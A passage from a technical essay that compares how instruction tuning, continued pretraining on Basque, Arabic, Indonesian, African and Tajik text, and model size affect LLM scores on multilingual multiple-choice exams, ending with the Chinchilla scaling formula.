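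### Exam questions in the training mixture

The dataset card lists 17 multiple-choice datasets among the training tasks, several of which contain exam questions or something close to them. ARC contains grade-school science questions, RACE contains reading-comprehension questions from English exams, and SciQ and OpenBookQA also test science. MMLU isn't on the list, but BLOOMZ and mT0 were trained on similar material before they were tested on Indonesian or Arabic exams.

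That practice was almost all in English. Of the 17 datasets, only C3, which is in Chinese, is not in English. xP3 includes Arabic and Indonesian in other tasks, such as translation, summarization and finding an answer in a passage. So when BLOOMZ picks the right letter on an Indonesian exam, it is probably using a skill it practiced mainly in English. This is cross-lingual transfer, but it may be only the answer format that transfers.

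The mixture also gives Indonesian more weight than pretraining did. In the card's figures, which are for xP3mt, Indonesian makes up 4.7% of the bytes and Arabic 4.8%, whereas BLOOM's pretraining text had almost four times as much Arabic as Indonesian. A shortage of Indonesian tuning data therefore probably does not explain why BLOOMZ gained less from size in Indonesian than in Arabic.

### The sizes received unequal amounts of tuning

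The 13 billion tokens usually given for BLOOMZ are the length of a full tuning run. The released models are checkpoints (copies saved earlier in the run) that the team chose by their results on validation tasks, and they received widely different amounts of tuning.

| BLOOMZ | Tuning tokens (billions) | mT0 | Tuning tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560M | 3.67 | 300M | 4.62 |
| 1.1B | 0.50 | 580M | 4.62 |
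| 1.7B | 8.39 | 1.2B | 4.62 |
| 3B | 8.39 | 3.7B | 1.85 |
| 7.1B | 4.19 | 13B | 1.29 |
| 176B | 2.09 | | |

BLOOMZ's accuracy jumps above chance between 1.1B and 1.7B parameters, where the amount of tuning also rises 17-fold. The 1.7B model may have learned to answer with letters because it had far more tuning, not because it is larger. The amount of tuning can't be the full explanation, since the 560M model had seven times as much as the 1.1B model and also stayed near chance. But the difference in tuning seriously weakens any claim that BLOOMZ crosses a size threshold between 1.1B and 1.7B.

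The same table suggests that mT0's gain in Indonesian came from size rather than extra tuning. The 3.7B model scored 13 points higher than the 1.2B model, even though it had only 40% as much tuning.

Among the BLOOMZ models, only the 1.7B and 3B had the same amount of tuning. The 3B scored 2.0 points higher in Indonesian and 6.0 points higher in Arabic. The 7.1B had half as much tuning as the 3B, which may partly explain why the gains from size appear to slow from 3B to 7.1B.

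Even the longest tuning was short compared with pretraining. If 4.7% of BLOOMZ 1.7B's tuning tokens were Indonesian, the model was tuned on about 0.4 billion Indonesian tokens, against about 4 billion in pretraining. Much of that tuning text was translation and summarization. Tuning is therefore unlikely to have added much knowledge of Indonesian school subjects.

### The gap between base and tuned models on other tasks

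Muennighoff and colleagues tested their models on three kinds of task they had kept out of the tuning data: working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the better continuation of a text, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Unlike exams, these tasks require no school knowledge, only understanding a few sentences and choosing between two or three options.

Tuning helped even at 560M parameters, and the gap between base and tuned models widened as size increased to 176B. The base 176B model scored close to chance, so the gap widened mostly because the tuned models improved. Muennighoff and colleagues think the base model did badly because its prompts had no solved examples and nobody had optimized their wording. If so, the gap overstates how much tuning added to the model's abilities, because some of the gain came from making existing abilities usable when the prompt contains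 only the question.

mT0 at 13B beat BLOOMZ at 176B on average, though not on every test. The table gives accuracy in percent with English instructions.

| Test | Task | mT0 13B | BLOOMZ 176B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | sentence completion | 81.4 | 72.5 |
| XStoryCloze | sentence completion | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| XWinograd | pronouns | 70.5 | 60.1 |
| XNLI | inference | 48.2 | 53.0 |

Muennighoff and colleagues attribute mT0's lead to its encoder-decoder design, its training on filling in hidden words, and its longer pretraining (1 trillion tokens, compared with 366 billion for BLOOM). The models differ in all three ways at once, so we can't tell from the result which difference matters. mT0 also doesn't lead on every exam, since even the 7.1B BLOOMZ beats mT0 13B in Arabic.

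These results also don't show how much tuning raised the exam scores of BLOOMZ and mT0. Neither the Indonesian nor the Arabic study tested the base BLOOM models, and mT5 can't sensibly be tested on exams without some tuning. Base and tuned models can be compared in other model families.

### Base and tuned pairs on the Arabic exams

Koto and colleagues tested eight pairs of base and tuned models on ArabicMMLU, with no solved examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent, and chance is 29.0%. Jais and AceGPT are Arabic-centric.

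| Family | Size | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | 13B | 32.2 | 54.8 | +22.6 |
| | 30B | 44.8 | 62.3 | +17.5 |
| AceGPT | 7B | 36.3 | 45.6 | +9.3 |
| | 13B | 46.1 | 52.6 | +6.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 7B | 33.4 | 33.4 | 0.0 |
| | 13B | 36.1 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Falcon | 7B | 31.1 | 27.7 | −3.4 |
| | 40B | 34.8 | 33.0 | −1.8 |

In both Arabic-centric families, the larger model gained less from tuning, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues found the opposite on their tasks. A likely reason is that the larger base models could already answer some questions in the required format, which left less for tuning to add.

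Instruction tuning helped the 30B Jais model more than the 13B model on Arabic-language questions, but less on other subjects. On the Arabic-language questions, which often come with long reading passages, tuning added 12 points at 13B and 27 at 30B. On the shorter questions in other subjects, it added 20 to 26 points at 13B and 15 to 19 at 30B.

Solved examples can give a base model part of the gain from tuning, but probably not all of it. The largest gain from examples for any base Jais or AceGPT model was 10 points. The same gain would bring the 30B base Jais to 54.8%, still 7.5 points below its tuned version without examples.

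Falcon 7B's drop in score after tuning may only reflect a change in which letter it chooses most often. Its scores before and after tuning are both in the range a model can get on this exam by choosing the same letter nearly every time, so the drop is not good evidence that tuning destroyed any knowledge.

### Does the base model have to know the language?

These pairs suggest that tuning helps only if the base model already knows the language, but a base model's exam score is a bad measure of what it knows. Jais 13B scored 3.9 points lower than LLaMA 2 13B before tuning and 18.8 points higher after it. Jais had read 116 billion tokens of Arabic, counting repeats, and its base score reflected almost none of what it had learned from them.

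AceGPT allows a closer comparison because it is LLaMA 2 with further training on Arabic text. At 13B, chat tuning alone left LLaMA 2's score unchanged. Training on Arabic text raised it by 10.0 points, and chat tuning after that added 6.5. At 7B, the Arabic training added only 2.9 points, but tuning then added 9.3. Part of what the 7B model learned from the Arabic text may have shown up in its score only after tuning.

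However, the pairs differ in their tuning data as well as in the base model's knowledge. The tuning data for Jais and AceGPT included Arabic as well as English, while the chat data for LLaMA 2 and Falcon was presumably mostly English. Tuning on Arabic instructions might have helped LLaMA 2 even without further pretraining. The kind of tuning could also matter, because training a model to hold a conversation gives it little practice in picking A, B, C or D and may leave it less suited to that format than its base version.

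BLOOMZ-P3, a 176B BLOOM model tuned only on English tasks, scored more than 50% higher than base BLOOM on sentence completion across several languages. This suggests that English tuning can help in other languages if the model was pretrained on enough text in them. English tuning data alone therefore wouldn't explain why tuning didn't improve LLaMA 2 in Arabic. However, the BLOOMZ-P3 evidence comes from sentence completion, not exams.

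Bactrian-X has the opposite combination, a base model trained on little or no Indonesian text and then tuned on instructions in 52 languages, including Indonesian. At 13B, the tuning raised LLaMA 1's IndoMMLU score from 25.3% to 30.3%, but that gain nearly vanishes under full-answer scoring. At 7B, there was almost no gain.

Koto and colleagues' subject scores are slightly more encouraging. Under full-answer scoring, Bactrian-X 13B scores 1.7 points higher than LLaMA 13B on the 16 ordinary school subjects, but 1.7 points lower on the nine local languages and cultures. These averages are recomputed from the published group scores. The gain on school subjects is about two standard errors, so it may be real, but it is small. Bactrian-X used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed, so heavier tuning could have produced a larger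 gain.

After tuning on xP3, BLOOM models improved on XNLI even in languages that nobody had deliberately put in their training data, such as Thai, which made up about 0.006% of the text, or some 20 million tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues checked whether the models could get the answers from surface differences between the sentences and concluded that they probably couldn't. A model may need much less text in a language for a test like XNLI than for a school exam.

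### Is tuning just practice for the test?

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) raise a general objection to comparisons between families. They argue that one family can beat another because its training included more of the kind of task in the test, such as multiple-choice questions, even if it never saw the test questions. They don't consider this cheating, but it makes scores hard to compare.

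They tested 56 base models, from 70M to 70B parameters, on the English MMLU. To compare models trained before and after November 2023, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computation used in pretraining, roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. r is the score expected by chance, c is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation, which came to about 7 points.

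Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and tested them again. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the training, and some that had scored at chance improved by double digits. The newer models' lead also shrank, to 0.8 points, without any extra training when the researchers scored MMLU by the probability of the answer texts, without listing the options.

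Individual model families changed just as much. Before practice, every Pythia model, trained on a curated collection of English text, scored no better than chance. Llama 2 did better, and Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining included instruction data, did best. After the same practice, the three families followed nearly the same curve. XGLM's flat scores on the Indonesian exams closely resemble Pythia's before practice, so they may be a poor guide to how XGLM would score with tuning.

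Practice on 64,000 examples also lowered the pretraining compute that models needed to score above chance, from about 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰. In the Pythia family, those amounts correspond to the 6.9B and 410M models. BLOOM 1.7B took about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations to pretrain, which is between the two, so by this measure it would score at chance in English if untuned but could do better with enough practice. The comparison is loose, since BLOOM divided its training among 46 languages, but it fits the idea that tuning allowed such a small model to score above chance.

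*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that scores corrected this way depend on the practice data, particularly for reasoning tasks, where different training sets can give the same base model quite different scores. The practice data for MMLU is mostly reading comprehension, while MMLU tests general knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly answer this concern by showing that practice on this data also removed the newer models' advantage on two other benchmarks. The data seems to need only to resemble the task, not to cover the same content.

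### What is left of the family differences?

After correction, model families differ little at equal computation, but they can still differ greatly at equal size. Training on more text can make up for having fewer parameters. Llama 3 8B scores about the same on MMLU as Llama 2 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. The smaller model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the larger on 2 trillion, so their training took similar amounts of computation.

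The study includes LLaMA and Falcon but not BLOOM, XGLM or mT5, and its exams are in English. Nobody gave the models in the Indonesian study equal practice before testing them. The closest check is full-answer scoring, which removes the need to choose a letter. It corrects only partly for unequal practice, because BLOOMZ and mT0 had also practiced giving short answers in words. The table shows the lead in percentage points on IndoMMLU under each scoring rule.

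| Comparison | Lead, first-token | Lead, full-answer |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 7.1B over XGLM 7.5B | 13.5 | 2.9 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B over Falcon 40B | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B over LLaMA 65B | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| mT0 13B over Falcon 40B | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| mT0 13B over LLaMA 65B | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Most of BLOOMZ's lead over XGLM disappears, and its lead over LLaMA 65B shrinks to about the size of the sampling error. BLOOMZ and XGLM are similar in size and were pretrained on similar amounts of Indonesian text, so instruction tuning was already the most obvious explanation for the gap between them.

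mT0's lead over LLaMA 65B doesn't shrink at all, even though full-answer scoring compresses most differences between models. Computation can't explain it either. By the formula above, mT0 13B took about a seventh as much computation as LLaMA 65B, and the formula probably overstates the cost of an encoder-decoder model. The rule that computation predicts the corrected score therefore fails here. The obvious difference is that mT0 had read Indonesian and LLaMA had read little or none.

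The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models is less clear for those released since 2024. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues name several model families, including Qwen, whose developers put instruction data into pretraining. These base models have already been trained on some of the kind of data that BLOOM got only from xP3, so instruction tuning should add less to their scores on exams with lettered answer choices.

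### How many languages should tuning include?

BLOOMZ and mT0 were each tuned on one fixed set of 46 languages, so we can't tell whether the small models would have done better with fewer. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) varied the number, tuning five base models (Qwen3 at 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B, and Gemma 3 at 1B and 4B) on 22 mixtures of one to ten languages. Each mixture had the same number of examples per language, with the same content translated into every language. With two tasks, this came to 220 training runs.

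The tasks were school arithmetic, in which the model writes out its reasoning, and API calling, in which it turns a request into a command for another program. Neither is a multiple-choice exam, so the results show how tuning transfers between languages without answer letters complicating the comparison.

Adding one language to the English tuning data usually raised scores, even in languages that weren't in the mixture. The table gives the median gain over English-only tuning, in percentage points.

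| Tested language | API calling | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Other non-English languages | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| English | 0.9 | 3.4 |

Some earlier studies found that multilingual tuning hurts English, but they replaced English examples with examples in other languages. Dhaliwal and colleagues kept all the English examples and added to them. As a result, a mixture of two languages has twice as many examples as one language alone, so the gains could come partly from more training. They let each model train until it stopped improving, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

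With more languages in the mixture, scores in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Bengali generally kept rising, while scores in high-resource languages leveled off. The one clear exception was the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, on API calling. Its high-resource scores peaked with four languages in the mixture and its low-resource scores with five, and both then fell slightly. It showed no such drop in arithmetic, and neither did the larger models on either task. Dhaliwal and colleagues advise limiting the number of languages for models up to 1B on structured tasks, but their evidence for this comes from one model on one task. Training on 46 languages may have been too many for the 560M BLOOMZ, but none of these runs used more than ten.

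In a regression over all the runs, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 30 points, or 9 per doubling. Including the tested language in the tuning data went with a gain of 8.9 points, about the same as doubling the model's size. Going from one tuning language to ten went with a further gain of about 3.6 points, less than half the gain from a doubling. The difference between the two model families was much larger than either language effect, with Qwen3 scoring 26.5 points higher than Gemma 3 at equal size. These figures apply to models between 0.6B and 8B on two tasks, and doubling model size raised scores much less on the exams.

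Tuning on a wider range of languages can also partly replace tuning on the tested language. Using the largest model of each family, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared tuning on English plus the tested language with tuning on a broader mixture that left the tested language out. For Spanish and Japanese, mixtures of six or nine languages did at least as well in every case. For low-resource languages, even the nine-language mixtures did as well in only 62.5% of cases and never did better.

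## How much does text in the language buy compared with parameters?

Neither more parameters nor more Basque text alone improved Llama 2 much in Basque. On Basque public-service exams, a model ten times larger than the smallest one scored 4 points higher. Training the smallest model on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque added 5 points, and doing both added 23. With Llama 3.1, a stronger starting model, the gain from doing both was roughly the sum of the separate gains. Training it on Basque text raised public-service exam scores about as much as making the model three and a half times larger. On exams that test the Basque language itself, the text helped more than making the model almost nine times larger.

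### The Basque experiment

Basque has no known related languages and makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, compared with 46% for English. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) puts the Basque share of Llama 2's training text below 0.005%, which would be at most 100 million tokens.

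In *Latxa*, Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B parameters. They collected Basque news, books, Wikipedia articles and web pages, removed duplicates and poor-quality documents, and kept 1.22 billion words, or 4.17 billion tokens. They added 0.9 billion tokens of English to preserve the models' existing abilities. Each model then trained on 10 billion tokens, which is about two passes over the mixture and 0.5% of the amount used in Llama 2's original training. Because every size trained on the same text, the results separate the effect of size from the effect of Basque text unusually well.

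The team also built four exams from questions first written in Basque.

| Exam | Questions | Content | Chance | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusExams | 16,774 | practice tests for public-sector jobs | 25.0 | 5 |
| EusProficiency | 5,169 | grammar, vocabulary and usage, from an advanced language certificate | 25.0 | 5 |
| EusTrivia | 1,715 | quiz questions, over half at elementary level | 26.6 | 5 |
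| EusReading | 352 | questions on long passages, from the same certificate | 25.8 | 1 |

EusReading prompts include only one solved example because more would not fit in most models' context windows. The models answer with a letter, and the solved examples suit Llama 2 and Latxa, which are base models.

Latxa could have scored well because its training text contained the questions. Etxaniz and colleagues searched the Basque corpus for runs of words shared with each question, after removing very common words. Among EusExams questions at least nine words long, 7.1% shared a nine-word run with the corpus. Among those at least fifteen words long, only 0.1% shared a fifteen-word run. The researchers attributed the shorter matches to names of laws, services and offices, and found no answers alongside the questions. They checked only the new Basque text, since Meta has not published Llama 2's training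 data.

### Size and text, separately and together

| Size | Model | EusExams | EusProficiency | EusTrivia | EusReading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Llama 2 | 28.8 | 24.1 | 29.5 | 27.3 |
| | Latxa | 33.8 | 30.3 | 42.2 | 25.0 |
| 13B | Llama 2 | 29.7 | 25.9 | 33.5 | 29.0 |
| | Latxa | 43.7 | 44.1 | 56.4 | 32.7 |
| 70B | Llama 2 | 33.1 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 27.8 |
| | Latxa | 51.9 | 60.7 | 62.5 | 50.6 |

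The next table gives the gain in points over Llama 2 7B from moving to 70B, from adding Basque text at 7B, and from doing both. The last column is the combined gain minus the sum of the two separate gains.

| Exam | Size alone | Basque text alone | Both | Extra from combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusExams | 4.2 | 5.0 | 23.1 | 13.8 |
| EusProficiency | 0.1 | 6.2 | 36.6 | 30.3 |
| EusTrivia | 8.9 | 12.7 | 33.0 | 11.4 |
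| EusReading | 0.6 | −2.3 | 23.3 | 25.0 |

On EusExams, each doubling in size added 1.3 points without further training on Basque text and 5.4 points with it. Etxaniz and colleagues contrast this with training from scratch, where a shortage of text usually limits a model more than its size does. Basque text could also make up for smaller size, as Latxa 7B scored at least as high as Llama 2 70B on every exam except EusReading, where the difference is within sampling error. But both models scored poorly, so this only shows that the 7B model was about as weak as one ten times its size.

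Training on Arabic and Indonesian text also helped only a little at 7B. Elhady and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on about as much text in each language as Latxa had in Basque, again with some English. Its score rose from 32.5% to 34.3% on ArabicMMLU and from 26.7% to 30.8% on IndoMMLU.

Part of the extra gain from combining size and text may come from the exam format. Etxaniz and colleagues also tested the models on XStoryCloze, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to two possible endings of a short story, without answer letters or solved examples. Chance is 50%, and Llama 2 scored 50.4% at 7B and 51.6% at 70B, while Latxa scored 65.5% and 70.6%. On this test, Basque text alone added 15 points at 7B, three quarters of the gain from text and size together. The smallest Latxa had clearly learned a good deal of Basque that its exam scores barely reflected.

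The 7B model may have lacked the knowledge the exams require or had trouble answering by letter in Basque. When Elhady and colleagues repeated its training, testing the model along the way, its average exam score rose by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of 10,000. Such an abrupt gain looks more like the model learning to use the answer format than gradually learning facts.

### Why XGLM and BLOOM stayed at chance

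The training text for XGLM and BLOOM deliberately included Basque, yet both models scored at chance on the new exams. XGLM 7.5B scored 24.6% on EusExams and 23.0% on EusProficiency, and BLOOM 7.1B scored 25.1% and 25.3%. Both had learned some Basque, since they scored about 57% on the story test, higher than Llama 2 at any size.

Etxaniz and colleagues suggest that English-centric models make better use of solved examples and have more general knowledge. Mistral 7B, an open model whose developers did not deliberately train it on Basque, scored 32.2% on EusExams. XGLM also scored near chance on MMLU in English, so the language itself probably has little to do with its failure in Basque.

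The amount of text may matter too. XGLM's training corpus had 105 million tokens of Basque, while Latxa's had 4.17 billion. Their tokenizers differ, but that can't account for a fortyfold gap. Still, a lack of Basque can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 7B was trained on very little Basque and scored 28.8% on EusExams.

So training text in a language does little for exam scores if the model is otherwise weak. However, XGLM and BLOOM had no instruction tuning, so their scores, like those of the untuned Jais 13B, may greatly understate what they had learned.

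### Better Basque than GPT-4 Turbo, but less knowledge

Latxa 70B scored 60.7% on the language certificate questions, compared with 56.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading closed model when Latxa came out. Latxa scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo on every other test, by 18 points on EusExams, 11 on EusTrivia and 25 on EusReading.

The EusTrivia results by category show the same pattern. Latxa scored 70.3% on language and literature, against 66.9% for GPT-4 Turbo, though with about 290 questions that lead is within sampling error. On mathematics and computing, Latxa scored 46.6%, far below GPT-4 Turbo's 84.7% and slightly below Yi 34B, an open model half its size with no deliberate training in Basque.

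Etxaniz and colleagues conclude that general abilities depend little on how well a model knows a particular language. If so, training on the same Basque text should produce a better Basque model when the starting model is better in English. Llama 3.1 made it possible to test this prediction within months.

### A stronger starting model

In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) made Llama-eus-8B by training Llama 3.1 8B on 521 million words of Basque, less than half as many as Latxa had. The last column of the table gives its average score on 12 Basque tests.

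| Model | Added Basque text | EusExams | EusProficiency | EusTrivia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 13B | yes | 43.7 | 44.1 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| Latxa 70B | yes | 51.9 | 60.7 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 45.7 | 32.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama-eus-8B | yes | 52.5 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 64.6 | 44.9 | 60.2 | 66.0 |

Llama-eus-8B ties with Latxa 70B on EusExams with about a ninth of the parameters. Training on Basque text explains only part of this, because Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.7% before any adaptation, more than Latxa 13B. On the language exam, where the starting model was weaker, Latxa 70B still leads Llama-eus-8B by 12 points.

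The prediction held, but Llama 3.1 was far better at Basque from the start, as well as better at English. Elhady and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on Basque text, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. Llama 2 7B scored 23.6 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.2. Llama 3.1 splits Basque into about a sixth fewer tokens, but that difference is much too small to explain the gap. Some of its advantage on the exams therefore probably comes from Basque text that Meta had already included in its training data.

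Adding still more Basque text made little difference. Corral and colleagues also trained versions of the 8B model on larger collections. Increasing the Basque tokens used in training from 6.2 billion to 13.8 billion raised the average across the 12 tests by only 0.6 points.

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, repeated the comparison of size and text with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1. They trained the 8B and 70B models on the Latxa corpus and on a million English instructions and answers generated with the same models. The instructions made little difference to these exam scores. The adapted 8B model scored 56.0% on EusExams with them and 55.1% without them.

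To express the value of the text as an increase in size, its gain at 8B can be compared with the gain from moving to 70B without it:

equivalent size multiple = (70/8)^(gain from text at 8B / gain from size without text)

| Exam | 8B | 8B + Basque | 70B | 70B + Basque | Equivalent size multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusExams | 46.2 | 56.0 | 63.3 | 71.6 | 3.5 |
| EusProficiency | 34.1 | 52.8 | 43.6 | 68.0 | more than 8.75 |
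| EusTrivia | 45.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| EusReading | 49.7 | 59.7 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 2.6 |

The last column assumes that each doubling between 8B and 70B adds the same number of points, and the EusReading figure is especially uncertain because that exam has few questions. The ordering still makes sense, because Basque text was worth the most on questions about Basque itself and less on questions that depend on other knowledge or on following a long passage.

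Combining size and text no longer gives a large extra gain. On EusExams, text adds 9.8 points at 8B and 8.3 at 70B. The larger model clearly gains more from the text only on EusProficiency. Llama 3.1 8B could already answer some of the questions by letter before adaptation, so its score could reflect what it learned from Basque text. This supports the suspicion that the smallest Latxa had learned more than its exam scores reflected.

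Basque speakers also preferred the adapted models. In a public comparison, about 1,680 participants wrote prompts and chose between two models' replies. On a scale where the average model gets 1,000, the original 8B model scored 722 and the adapted one 1,038. The adapted 70B model reached 1,141, close to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1,153. But the closed models had by then also overtaken the adapted open ones on the language exam, EusProficiency, where GPT-4o scored 74.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81.6%, against 68.0% for the adapted 70B model.

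### Hong Kong, Africa and Tajikistan

For *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compiled 26,698 questions in the traditional Chinese characters used in Hong Kong. They tested Llama 3 and Llama-3-Taiwan, a version trained further on traditional Chinese data, and gave the models no solved examples.

| Size | Llama 3 | Llama-3-Taiwan | Gain |
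|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 45.1 | 51.9 | 6.8 |
| 70B | 59.2 | 67.4 | 8.2 |

The gains from size and from added training again roughly add up. Here, size raised the score about twice as much as added training did, and the adapted 8B model remains 7 points below the ordinary 70B one. Qwen2.5 7B, from a family whose developer works largely in Chinese, scored 57.2%, which is closer to the 70B Llama 3 than the adapted 8B model came.

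Better knowledge of the language may explain only part of the Taiwan models' gain. Both sizes improved most in science and mathematics, by 13.9 points, and much less in the humanities, by 3.4 points at 8B and 5.3 at 70B. Better reading of Chinese should have helped at least as much with history and literature, so the added training may have included scientific material or practice on similar questions. Nearly a third of the exam comes from a Taiwanese test, which may also suit these models.

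In African languages, adding training text has raised exam scores far less than adding parameters. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 base models on about 26 billion tokens, most of them in 20 African languages, and tested them on AfriMMLU, a translation of part of MMLU. Without the added text, the 4B model scored 33.6% and the 12B model scored 48.2%. The best training mixture for each size, which included computer code, mathematics and pairs of translated sentences, added 3.2 points at 4B and 0.3 at 12B.

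The contrast with Basque has at least two possible causes. One is that most of the African languages had far less distinct text, only 92 million tokens in the case of Tswana. Another is the kind of exam. On 270 MMLU questions translated into Basque, Sainz and colleagues found that Basque text added 6.7 points at 8B and only 0.4 at 70B. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it matches the African pattern. A large model may have already learned the content of an American exam from English text and be able to process the translation well enough to use it.

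Training on text in the tested languages has had mixed results for smaller models. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) reports gains of up to 8 points on AfriMMLU for Llama 3.1 8B after training on African text. Scores hardly changed in languages absent from that text, so the gains came from seeing text in the tested languages, not from further training in general. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), Qwen3 1.7B stayed close to chance on the same test with or without continued pretraining.

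A study of Tajik shows that a small model can get better at predicting text without getting much better at answering questions about it. *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (2026) describes training that changes only a small set of added parameters and uses at most about 21 million tokens per pass. The table gives the model's average prediction error (loss) on Tajik passages, where lower is better, and its accuracy on 900 questions about those passages, where chance is 25%.

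| Model | Loss | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4.25 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, adapted | 2.80 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.69 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, adapted | 2.40 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.14 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.74 | 57.9 |

The adapted 1.7B model predicts Tajik text better than the ordinary 8B model, but its accuracy on the questions is 25 points lower. The training was too light to establish what billions of tokens of Tajik would do, but it shows that a model can get better at predicting Tajik text without getting much better at understanding it.

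### What adaptation can damage

Training only on the new language can destroy a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Elhady and colleagues built a test called Copain to measure that ability without using language. The prompt shows a few lists, each followed by one of its items, such as "85, 24, 63: 85". The model has to infer the rule, in this case to pick the largest number, and apply it to a new list.

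The table gives each model's average on the four Basque exams, followed by its Copain score. English made up 20% of the tokens in the mixed version.

| Model | Before | Basque and English | Basque only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.4 / 44.7 | 34.1 / 43.4 | 28.9 / 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.5 / 49.2 | 42.5 / 47.8 | 35.2 / 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 / 41.3 | 55.8 / 42.0 | 54.8 / 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.2 / 51.9 | 49.4 / 50.2 | 46.0 / 43.6 |

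Trained on Basque alone, Llama 2 7B lost more than half of its Copain score and gained almost nothing on the exams. It still predicted Basque text nearly as well as the version trained with English in the mix (perplexity 3.6 against 3.4). Its Copain score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and then recovered only partly, while its parameters moved much further from their original values than they did when English was included.

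Elhady and colleagues found that English text was needed only during the first tenth of the training. With English limited to that period, Llama 2 7B averaged 35.1% on the exams, slightly more than with English throughout. Training without any English worked about as well when the parameters were repeatedly averaged with their earlier values, which keeps them from changing too fast. Llama 3.1 8B hardly needed either method, probably because Basque was less new to it.

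Including English in the training mixture does not always prevent scores from falling. In Arabic, Llama 2 7B fell from 44.7% to 32.6% on Copain even with English in the mixture, and in Indonesian it fell to 30.8%. Yu and colleagues found that training Gemma 3 12B on text in the African languages and four widely used ones, without code or mathematics, lowered its AfriMMLU score from 48.2% to 46.7% but improved its translations. Adding code and other material brought the exam score back to its original level.

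Adaptation can also weaken a model in languages it already handled well. When Sainz and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Basque text alone, its score on school arithmetic fell from 87.2% to 68.4% in English and from 78.8% to 61.2% in Spanish. Including English instructions in the training data limited the English loss to 6 points.

Larger models seem to lose less of their English performance when adapted to another language. In the Tajik study, adaptation lowered the English MMLU score by 9.4 points for the 0.6B model and by 3.3 for the 1.7B model. The 70B Llama 3.1 stayed at 94.8% on English arithmetic after training on Basque text and English instructions, but its accuracy at choosing the right ending for an English story dropped from 85.4% to 79.0%.

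## Why does size help less when a language has little text?

How well a model predicts text in a language depends on its parameter count and on how much text in that language it trained on. When that text is scarce, most of the avoidable error comes from the shortage, which extra parameters can't fix, so beyond a certain size they barely improve the predictions. Training on other languages partly makes up for the shortage, and related languages help more than distant ones.

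### The scaling formula

To compute a model's loss, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to each token in a test text and average over all tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since even a perfect model can't predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

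For a language with 4 billion tokens of text, about as much Basque as the Latxa team collected, a 7B model has a size term of 406.4/(7 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 0.18 and a text term of 410.7/(4 × 10⁹)^0.28 = 0.84. Increasing the model to 70B parameters lowers the size term to 0.08, while ten times as much text lowers the text term to 0.44. The table compares these gains with those for 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Llama 2.

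| Training text | Drop in loss from 7B to 70B | Drop in loss from ten times the text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 trillion tokens | 0.10 | 0.07 |

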